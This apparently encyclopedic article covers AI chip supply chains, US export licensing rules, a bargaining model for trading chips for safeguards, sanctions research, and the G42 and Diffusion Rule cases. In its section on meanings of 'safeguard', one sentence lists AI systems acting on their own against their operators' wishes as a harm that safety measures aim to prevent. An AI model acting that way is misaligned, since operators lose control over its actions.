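# Export controls and technical standards as bargaining instruments in diplomacy over AI safeguards

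## What is being bargained over

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to build, test or manage a product or process. Governments have long used both in security and trade policy, and now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). A state that controls advanced AI chips, AI models or the standards for them can offer other states access or withhold it, and can ask in return for investment, political alignment or safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from AI.

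The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the US debate over such exchanges in December 2024 after dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics. Some Americans wanted to keep the best technology within a small group of allies, while others wanted to sell it widely before Chinese suppliers could. A middle position, which Carnegie called a "strategy of leverage", was to use AI exports to extract concessions. Its supporters included people promoting international standards for AI safety and security.

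### The supply chain

Withholding something hurts the other side only if they cannot easily get it elsewhere. AI depends on several steps, known as chokepoints, that few firms or states can perform.

The chain begins with the machines that make chips, a market led by five firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. According to *Beyond Chips*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chip-making equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, says these machines are necessary for chips below 7 nanometres (the industry's label for a manufacturing generation, where smaller is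 newer) and puts the price of one above $150 million. Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* says the United States and its partners also control many lesser-known inputs.

Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading AI chips, and the main design software comes from two US firms, Cadence and Synopsys. The American Action Forum reports that chips designed by US firms supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Other organizations own many of the Nvidia chips. China's main designer is Huawei. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

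The American designers rely on other firms to fabricate their chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Samsung, in South Korea, makes advanced chips too. China's SMIC is limited to 7 nanometres, according to an undated MacroPolo profile.

Memory is currently the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply it in quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) described all three as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.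 The four American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output. A country that wants to make its own AI chips therefore needs a supply of memory as well as a factory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it gets no foreign memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, at the end of 2025. Using customs records and data on domestic production, it calculates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries together have less than a fifth. When Epoch AI counted large AI clusters in May 2025, Germany, France and Japan played only marginal roles,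 despite their long-standing strength in scientific supercomputing.

Developers use this compute to train and run models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leading American developers, and DeepSeek is among the best known in China. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. This makes weights much harder to keep in one country than chips. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell use of the model over a network, so the developer or its government can cut a customer off. In 2026 the US administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds.

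Remote access complicates export controls on chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The practice is common, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. It also meant that a Chinese company could rent chips in Southeast Asia that US law kept it from importing. US officials had advised that export law did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they ship nothing to their customers, but changed this position in November 2026.

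### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for most of the Commerce Department's controls on civilian and dual-use technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Most US commercial exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it.

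An exporter first finds the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The exporter then looks up the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, where an X means that the export needs a licence. For some items, including AI chips, the regulations name the destinations in the text instead. Next, the exporter checks the recipient and the intended use. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception and applies for a licence if none fits.

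The regulations sort countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, which covers states under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (October 2023) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also cover subsidiaries abroad, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

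A licence requirement is not a ban. What matters to the buyer is how officials approach the application, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's briefing, sets out the policies for AI chips since November 2026:

- Presumption of approval: officials expect to grant the licence. This applies to the United Arab Emirates and to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which take in other Gulf states and much of Central Asia.
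- Case-by-case review: officials decide on the facts of each application. This applies to certain less powerful chips for China and Macau.
- Presumption of denial: officials expect to refuse. This applies to all other transactions that involve Macau or Group D:5.

Firms are more likely to apply for an export licence when refusal is not the default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China, and the bureau therefore expected about 100 more applications a year. The 2018 act let it make that change without prior public notice or comment. This speed is useful to a government that wants something to trade, but it also lets the government revise the policy again just as quickly.

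End-use controls attach to a purpose instead of a destination. The older ones concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applied the technique to compute. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from Group D:5 or Macau access to a large volume of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of computing power that officials can add up across a data centre. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling the bureau set in January 2026 for case-by-case sales to China. (The November text has "super intelligence" where older ones have "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434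 changed the official vocabulary. The chips are the same.)

US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. An AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American machines can meet that test. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the item, destination, user and use, and many foreign-made goods that fall under US law need none.

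In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its claim of jurisdiction to foreign chip-making machines that contain any US-origin integrated circuit. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, that covers virtually every such machine in the world. The same package covered high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers that month, before the US controls effectively closed the Chinese market to this Korean product.

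The United States still needs other governments to cooperate on export controls. Since 2022, it has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's access to chip-making equipment. The American Action Forum notes that US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, which lets foreign firms sell what American suppliers cannot.

### Standards, regulations and conformity assessment

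A technical standard is voluntary until a law or a contract requires it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies, specifies how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses, including by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A regulation binds everyone within its scope, and the authorities can punish breaches. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market. States can combine the two by writing a law in general terms and leaving the technical detail to a standard, which gives the people who draft the standard some influence over who can sell what.

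Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The January 2026 chip rule requires something similar. Before chips can be exported to China under case-by-case review, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm their technical capabilities, including processing performance and memory bandwidth. The laboratory may have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it chooses the sample it tests. It checks the chips against the exporter's own licence application rather than a published standard, but as with ordinary certification, the government need not take the seller's word. Whoever decides which laboratories qualify has some power over the trade, and under this rule they must have their headquarters in the United States.

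### Three meanings of "safeguard"

Governments that bargain over AI often say they want safeguards, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In debates on export control, "safeguards" tends to mean protecting chips and model weights against theft and diversion (the transfer of exported goods to a user or country that the licence does not allow). The American Action Forum uses the word this way when it describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require better tracking of advanced chips. Advocates of tight control worry about friendly countries too. They told Carnegie that a government with physical access to a data centre could more easily steal model weights, or even seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was close.

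People who work on AI safety use "safeguards" to mean measures that make models less dangerous, such as testing before release, monitoring of use, incident reporting and human control of weapons. They want to prevent harms including AI systems acting on their own against their operators' wishes, the spread of AI-powered weapons, and failures of critical infrastructure. A model trained in a perfectly secure data centre can still pose any of these risks.

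States with less advanced AI, which neither build leading models nor make leading chips, have a further concern. They want protection from harm by systems that others built, and they want some guarantee that nobody will cut them off from systems on which they have come to depend. In Carnegie's interviews, opponents of tight control warned that countries such as India and the UAE, which had tentatively joined US-led work on AI safety, might walk away if Washington curtailed their access to chips and models. (Nuclear law has an older sense again, the inspection of peaceful facilities.)

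Securing chips and weights does not make models safe, and much confusion in this diplomacy comes from assuming that it does. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that a laboratory has checked the hardware. None of the conditions in the bureau's summary concerns how the buyer tests a model or what the model can do. A government that obtains such terms has protected a technological lead and perhaps kept some chips from a hostile military, but it has not obtained a commitment on AI safety.

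The two aims overlap. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, so some safety measures depend on security. Carnegie also records the argument that exporting large computing clusters would bring more competitors into the race for advanced AI and leave all of them less room for careful testing. That is a reasonable case for restricting supply, but it depends on the few remaining developers using the extra room for testing, which export licences for other parties' chips do not require them to do.

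In these bargains, the Gulf states can offer capital and energy, which American technology companies need for new data centres. Several middle-income countries host data centres or offer growing markets. The United States now requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as to wealthy Singapore, because it sees a risk that the chips will be diverted from there.

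| Party | What it holds | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, most AI compute, leading models, legal reach over foreign-made chips | A lasting lead over China, security for its technology, foreign markets |
| China | Its own chip and model makers, a large market for foreign suppliers | Advanced chips, memory and chip-making machines, or independence from foreign suppliers |
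| European Union | A large market and binding AI rules; ASML's machines, through the Netherlands | Access to chips and leading models, influence over rules abroad |
| Equipment and chip suppliers (Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea) | Lithography, fabrication, packaging, memory | Sales in both the US and Chinese markets, a say in US controls |
| Gulf investors | Capital, energy, sites for data centres | Advanced chips and a leading role in AI |
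| Low- and middle-income states | Growing markets; in some cases data centres | Affordable and reliable access, protection from harm, a say in the rules |

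## How withholding technology creates bargaining power

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's survey of the US debate, called its three camps control, diffusion and leverage.

Most supporters of control are either national security officials or analysts who expect AI to become far more powerful within a few years. They would supply the technology only to the English-speaking intelligence partners, allies with a key role in the supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps a few other democracies. They would exclude India, Turkey and the Gulf states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in a June 2024 memo. The argument is that if AI can soon speed up science, design biological weapons and break into computer networks, whoever controls it gains a great deal of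 power, and even a short delay for rivals may be worth having.

US businesses are the main supporters of diffusion. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed controls on model weights, and chipmakers were sceptical of wider controls on hardware. Some scholars agree with them because they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and think a country gains more from using it widely than from getting it first. They point out that British controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms, and that US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow.

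Supporters of leverage would sell chips, but on terms negotiated country by country. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted those terms to concern AI alone. A government that wanted chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, set up a safety institute and require data centre operators to check who their customers are. Other supporters, many of them in traditional foreign policy, would ask for almost anything the United States wants.

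The Biden administration tried to combine all three in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), close allies could import chips freely and arms-embargoed countries could import none. Each country in between could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. Washington's leverage came from its offer to double that cap for countries that signed an agreement with it.

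### A model of the bargain

A simple bargaining model shows what such an offer can achieve. A state that wants chips (the buyer) values access to them at V. Its outside option, the best it can do without a deal, is worth A. The seller asks for a safeguard that reduces the buyer's payoff by c, through expense, delay or lost freedom of action. The seller gains g from the sale and s from the safeguard, and nothing without a deal.

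Suppose a deal is worth V to the buyer before subtracting c, the cost of the safeguard, and refusing leaves the buyer with A. The buyer will accept the safeguard without further payment only if V − c ≥ A. The most burdensome safeguard the seller can get without paying therefore costs the buyer V − A, which is a reasonable measure of the seller's leverage.

In a hypothetical example, V = 100, c = 20, s = 30 and g = 10. If the buyer's outside option is worth 40, a deal leaves the buyer 40 better off (100 − 20 − 40) and the seller 40 better off (10 + 30). If the two sides agree to split the total gain equally, neither has to pay the other anything extra, because their gains are already equal.

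Now another supplier appears, and the buyer's outside option rises to 70. The buyer gains only 10 from the deal, while the seller still gains 40. An equal split of the total gives each side 25, so the seller has to give the buyer 15, perhaps through a lower price or a favour on another issue.

| Buyer's outside option (A) | Costliest safeguard it accepts unpaid (V − A) | Buyer's gain before payment | Seller's gain before payment | Seller pays, on an equal split |
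|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | −10 | 40 | 25 |

Leverage shrinks as the buyer's alternatives improve, and a seller with little leverage has to pay for safeguards. If the buyer's best alternative is worth 90, the buyer refuses the safeguard unless the seller pays at least 10. The seller still has good reason to pay, because the safeguard is worth more to it than it costs the buyer.

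In practice neither side knows the other's numbers. If the seller thinks the buyer's outside option is worth 40 when it is worth 90, it will demand the safeguard for nothing and lose the deal. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will offer 25 for a safeguard it could have had for nothing. Winter-Levy warned that the US government could make either mistake. If it underrates its chips, it may give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and if it overrates them, it may lose the market to China. Overrating them is an easy mistake for Americans to make, since other governments may not share Silicon Valley's view of how much AI matters.

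The three camps in Washington can be read as disagreeing about these quantities. Supporters of control think the sale itself does harm, so g is negative. Supporters of diffusion expect A to rise soon and think the seller would permanently lose a market if a deal failed, which is worse than getting nothing. Supporters of leverage think V − A is large now but will fall as Chinese chip output grows, so they want to bargain soon.

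Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the size of V. It argues that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms, citing DeepSeek, which released a strong model cheaply despite limited computing resources. Smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore also improves the outside option. These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls can stop Chinese AI, which is Chatham House's main concern, but weaker reasons to doubt that chips can be traded for concessions. A better algorithm can raise the value of each chip as well as reduce the number needed, and a buyer that could manage without American chips may still give something up to have them.

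### Threats and assurances

The model assumes that the seller would walk away if the buyer refused the safeguard. Under the model's payoffs, however, the seller would then gain 10 by selling the chips without conditions and nothing by refusing to sell. A buyer that knows this has little reason to accept conditions.

The threat is credible only if the seller has some reason to refuse. It may want to protect its reputation with the next buyer, or have a licensing procedure that is hard to override. The US procedure helps because the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each vote to deny an application or add conditions, and a dispute between them can in theory go all the way to the president. A shortage of chips helps even more, because the seller can find another buyer for any chips the first one turns down.

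A threat also needs a matching promise, called an assurance. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied coercion, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that an order to stop or be shot works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. In diplomacy over technology, the assurance is that access will follow compliance and will continue.

In the model, a buyer with good alternatives will comply only if the seller is fairly reliable. Suppose there is a chance q that the seller will cut the buyer off after it has paid for the safeguard, leaving it with its outside option, A. Complying is worth (1 − q)V + qA − c on average. The buyer should still comply if q is no more than two-thirds when its outside option is 40, but no more than one-third when its outside option is 70.

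This assumes that the buyer can go back to its alternative, which may not be true. Winter-Levy reports that the Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, then had to wait for US licences while Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that Washington was unreliable. The seller faces a similar risk once it has shipped the chips, because the buyer can then neglect the safeguard. Delivering in stages reduces both risks.

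Recent US policy has given buyers little assurance that offers will last. The diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration scrapped it that month. A government negotiating for the doubled quota would have lost the offer about four months after it appeared. Chatham House notes that the later easing of controls on Nvidia's H200 came with a 25 percent tariff, while Congress was trying to tighten controls. Such frequent changes weaken threats as well as promises, because a buyer that dislikes the current terms may do better by waiting.

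### Suppliers acting together

A buyer's outside option also depends on what other suppliers do. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why a few states have so much influence over those suppliers. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or deny others the use of it. They called these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Chip licensing has some of both, since officials can refuse a licence and can learn from the application who is building a data centre and where.

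The classic case is from finance. In a reply to Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Eric Lorber described how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in Iran and using American financial markets. Many left Iran. The United States could do this largely on its own because so much of the world's finance passes through it. But the chip industry depends on companies in several countries, so Washington needs the cooperation of other supplier governments. The Dutch can deny Chinese chipmakers ASML's most advanced machines, which have no substitute. Japan and South Korea can undercut a purely American ban because Tokyo Electron and the Korean memory makers compete directly with US firms. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Washington wants to bargain with and could also make chips for Chinese designers.

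Each supplier has an incentive to let the others hold back while it sells. In the earlier example, one defector might raise the buyer's outside option from 40 to 70. The defector would get the sales, and the remaining suppliers would have to start paying for safeguards they used to get free. (Standards pose a different problem, because everyone can gain by choosing the same one.)

Washington can try to compel its partners through its legal reach over foreign-made goods, but partners can retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if the United States restricted chip exports even to its allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to ban more chip-making equipment or to limit the servicing of machines already in China. At worst, they might lift existing controls, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. Allies that could no longer rely on American chips would also have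 a reason to help China make more.

Past attempts to force cooperation went badly. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known statistical study of sanctions, describes how the United States tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s by making companies cancel existing contracts. US firms and their European subsidiaries protested strongly. From the 1980s, Britain and other countries passed laws to stop their companies from complying with such American controls. Hufbauer and colleagues concluded that a government should either act alone or win its allies' genuine cooperation.

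### Linking chips to other issues

A seller can ask for a concession that has nothing to do with AI. Making a deal on one subject depend on a concession on another is called issue linkage. Winter-Levy listed many concessions the United States could ask of a buyer, such as keeping its distance from Huawei, supporting an American position at the United Nations, allowing military basing, or ceasing to arm a side in a civil war. Linkage can make a deal possible when the buyer has nothing to offer on AI that the seller wants.

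It also makes safeguards compete with every other demand. In the example with an outside option of 40, the buyer will accept at most 60 in unpaid concessions. A safeguard that costs it 20, a trade concession that costs 25 and a break with Huawei that costs 20 add up to 65, so it will refuse the package. At least one demand has to be dropped or reduced, and the safeguard may well have the weakest lobby. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a government that trades advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans, which would please farmers but waste much of the leverage.

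Linked deals are also slow. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker Microsoft's agreement with G42 and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. A policy of separate bargains with every country would require departments that are already short of staff to conduct dozens of negotiations and make thousands of licensing decisions. If they fell behind, the United States could unintentionally export very little.

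How a buyer reacts also depends on whether it sees the offer as a reward. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), written when most scholars studied threats, the political scientist David Baldwin argued that whether something counts as a reward or a punishment depends on what the other side expected beforehand. A licence looks like a reward to a country that never had advanced chips. But if Washington imposes a worldwide licence requirement to bargain over exemptions, countries that used to buy freely will see a punishment. Baldwin also noted that promises tend to burden the sender when they succeed, because it then has to deliver, while threats tend to do so when they fail. In a chip deal, however, the buyer pays for the chips, so keeping the promise may earn the seller money.

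### The record of economic sanctions

There is no large set of past chip bargains to study, so the closest substitute is research on economic sanctions, which governments have also used to extract concessions by withholding trade.

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases from 1914 to 2000, splitting those with several targets or phases to give 204 episodes. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 9 or more as a success, so a partly achieved goal with a modest contribution from sanctions was enough. By this measure, 70 episodes succeeded, or 34 percent. The success rate was about the same in Hufbauer's 2014 update, which covered 224 episodes.

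Robert Pape thought these standards much too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. The 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study listed 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted 5, which brought the success rate below 5 percent. He found that force or the threat of force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had made no meaningful concession in 8, that 6 were commercial disputes, and that 3 were indeterminate.

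Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin later explored the possibility that scholars and policymakers disagree about sanctions because they are talking about different things, which seems true of this dispute too. Pape's number is a concern for a government that hopes to obtain safeguards with chips alone, but the Hufbauer figure is more relevant if chips are one item in a larger negotiation.

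Three of the disputed cases concern nuclear technology, and they come closest to bargaining over AI safeguards:

- **South Korea:** in the mid-1970s the United States and Canada pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and it did. Pape accepted this as a success, though he found the causes unclear.
- **Taiwan:** Hufbauer says that the mere threat of sanctions ended its pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Pape counted the same case as a failure, because Taiwan went on reprocessing fuel after promising to stop.
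- **The European Community and Japan:** in 1977 they agreed to Canada's demand that they not pass Canadian uranium on to others. Pape called the case indeterminate, since there was no evidence that they had ever done so.

A promise on AI safeguards could fail because the buyer breaks it without anyone noticing, or because the buyer promised only what it was already doing.

The model suggests that a seller may get its way before it withholds anything. Earlier studies could not test this because they included few cases in which sanctions were threatened but never imposed. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Targets gave in, at least partly, in 27 percent of all cases. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate to 41 percent, or 576 cases. In 262 of these, the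 target settled or gave in before sanctions began, and in 314 it did so afterwards.

Threats worked somewhere between 19 and 46 percent of the time. The higher figure comes from dividing 262 by 567, but the 567 cases leave out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. The lower figure assumes that all 845 cases of imposed sanctions began with a threat. Nearly half the cases are also pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. Even so, many concessions came early. Targets that expect to give in have good reason to do so before they suffer any damage, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on the targets most willing to resist. Statistical tests on these data have found less support for more detailed bargaining models, especially for the period after sanctions begin.

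Other findings fit the idea that leverage depends on outside options. In the Hufbauer study, successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4, and the study points out that time lets a target find other suppliers. Another power helped the target in 23 percent of failures but only 11 percent of successes. Causation could partly run the other way, since a target that holds out longer has more time to attract help. According to Hufbauer's update, the United States succeeded in 10 of the 19 episodes in which it acted alone before 1970, but in only 11 of 54 since then.

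The evidence on whether coalitions make sanctions more effective is mixed. Morgan and colleagues found that multilateral sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time and unilateral ones 31 percent, under their strict definition of success. Hufbauer and colleagues found no overall difference in international cooperation between successes and failures, but among episodes with the most ambitious goals, the successful ones had more cooperation. Allies may therefore matter a great deal when the goal is a large concession, even if they are unnecessary for a small one.

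Chip controls differ from sanctions in ways that affect how much of this carries over. Pape defined sanctions as pressure on a whole economy to change a government's policy. He distinguished them from a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to slow its military progress. The target can't end such an embargo by behaving differently, so Pape did not regard it as coercion. US chip controls on China have mostly worked like a strategic embargo. A licence that a friendly country can obtain by meeting conditions is much closer to sanctions, although it offers access instead of imposing pain.

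The costs of sanctions and chip controls also differ. Successful sanctions, excluding those on Iraq in the 1990s, cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income, compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. Going without the best chips may cost a country very little today and a great deal in ten years, or little even then if AI proves less useful than expected. That uncertainty makes it harder for either side to judge the other's leverage.

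With those cautions, the record suggests that sanctions work better when the request is modest and the target is a friendly government. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of episodes with modest goals and 30 percent of all others. Where relations had been cordial, 46 percent of episodes succeeded, compared with 19 percent where they had been antagonistic. Asking a Gulf partner to report AI incidents would fall into the more successful category on both measures, while asking China to limit the development of its most advanced models would be an ambitious demand on a rival. Chip controls are also trade controls used without financial sanctions, a type of measure that succeeded only 25 percent of the time.

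### Trading a security control

If chips are too dangerous to export, a concession on tariffs shouldn't change that. If a government relaxes a security control in exchange for such a concession, allies and buyers may conclude that the danger was never very great and that the control was really commercial.

Bargaining with export controls can damage cooperation among suppliers. The United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up some of their firms' sales to China on security grounds. After it relaxed its own controls on the H200 and put a tariff on the chip, both had reason to wonder why their companies should keep forgoing sales. Buyers may also decide to wait for better terms. Yet a government that never trades its controls gives the other side no reason to comply with anything, so it may slow a rival down but can't obtain a safeguard that way.

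One reply is that a control can protect security and provide leverage if the government states beforehand what would allow it to be lifted. In the example, suppose that exporting chips without a safeguard does the seller 25 worth of harm. Selling without conditions now leaves it 15 worse off (10 − 25), so its refusal is credible. If the safeguard removes that harm and adds a benefit of 5, it is still worth 30, and the seller gains 15 from a deal that includes it (10 − 25 + 30). A trade concession worth 30 would give the same total, but the harm would remain. With the safeguard, the seller lifts the control because the reason for it has gone, and can tell its allies so.

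Stated conditions also give the buyer some assurance, because it knows what it must do. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed that Washington tell countries in the middle group that they could earn the treatment given to close allies, a possibility the diffusion rule had not mentioned. It advised against specifying the exact reforms, though, to keep bargaining leverage. A seller that publishes its full terms can't easily ask for more from a buyer that would have given more, but if it keeps them vague, the buyer may doubt that any reform will be enough.

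Conditions of this sort work best when a safeguard directly reduces the harm that justified the control. If Washington fears that chips will be diverted from a friendly country, it can relax the control once better tracking and inspection are in place. China is a harder case because US officials object to China itself having so much advanced computing power. A Chinese commitment to test models before release could make everyone safer without answering that objection. To trade chips for that commitment, the United States would have to decide that the added safety was worth losing some of its lead.

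## Conditions attached to chip export licences

The US government grants export licences to companies, but a licence becomes something like a contract between states when American officials withhold it until the importing country's government makes its own promises.

A US scheme from 2024 followed the usual steps. Since October 2023, US companies had needed licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, the Commerce Department then let data centres in the region apply to become "validated end users", which American suppliers could serve under a general authorisation. An applicant had to disclose its current and potential customers, business activities, access restrictions and cybersecurity. It also had to agree to file reports and admit US inspectors, and its government might have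 to give assurances about secure use. The department would then allow it limited quantities of certain types of chip.

Limiting the quantity of chips gives the US government leverage over the importer after the first delivery, because an importer that breaks the terms can lose the next one. Chips already delivered are harder to get back. The importer has duties for as long as it uses the chips, while the US government promises only permission, which it can withdraw.

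### Microsoft and G42

G42, an Emirati AI company, used to work with Huawei, which designs chips and runs data centres. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said the administration wanted to encourage G42 to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei. In return for giving up its Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, G42 got Microsoft's investment and partnership, and a better chance of obtaining US chips.

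The two companies also announced a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, to follow best practice in developing and using AI securely and responsibly. Responsible development could include model safety, but the phrase is vague, and the demand officials discussed in public was for a break with Chinese suppliers. Removing Huawei equipment makes it harder for China to get American chips or model weights through G42, but it does not affect what G42's own models can do.

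The large chip approvals that G42 had been waiting for came only in late 2025 and 2026, under a different president.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set licence terms for every country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 allies and partners whose buyers would have needed no licence: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries. Arms-embargoed countries faced refusal. For most other countries, officials would presume approval until the country reached its cap.

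The White House said a country could double its cap of 50,000 chips through an agreement that would also align its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with American ones. No other American offer has so explicitly tied chips to policy alignment.

Each customer could import up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without a licence.

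The rule also split the 2024 scheme for data centres into two kinds of approval. "National" approval let a company build in specified places up to a specified size. "Universal" approval let companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Companies with universal approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. A company with 100,000 chips could therefore have placed 25,000 outside this group, but it would have needed at least four host countries to do so, because each could hold at most 7,000. No such host could have held a large share of an American company's computing power, which would have protected the US lead and limited what a host could threaten to seize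 or switch off.

Both kinds of operator had to meet eligibility requirements and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These terms would have protected chips from diversion and kept most AI computing power in friendly countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

The rule secured none of this in practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts that American companies, partners and allies objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. During those 18 months, exporters worked from guidance about which parts still applied.

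### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration returned to bargaining country by country and added a demand for investment in the United States. In May 2025 it signed a framework on AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati commitments included matching their AI plans at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States, and its government had to give the US government assurances before Saudi companies could buy advanced chips.

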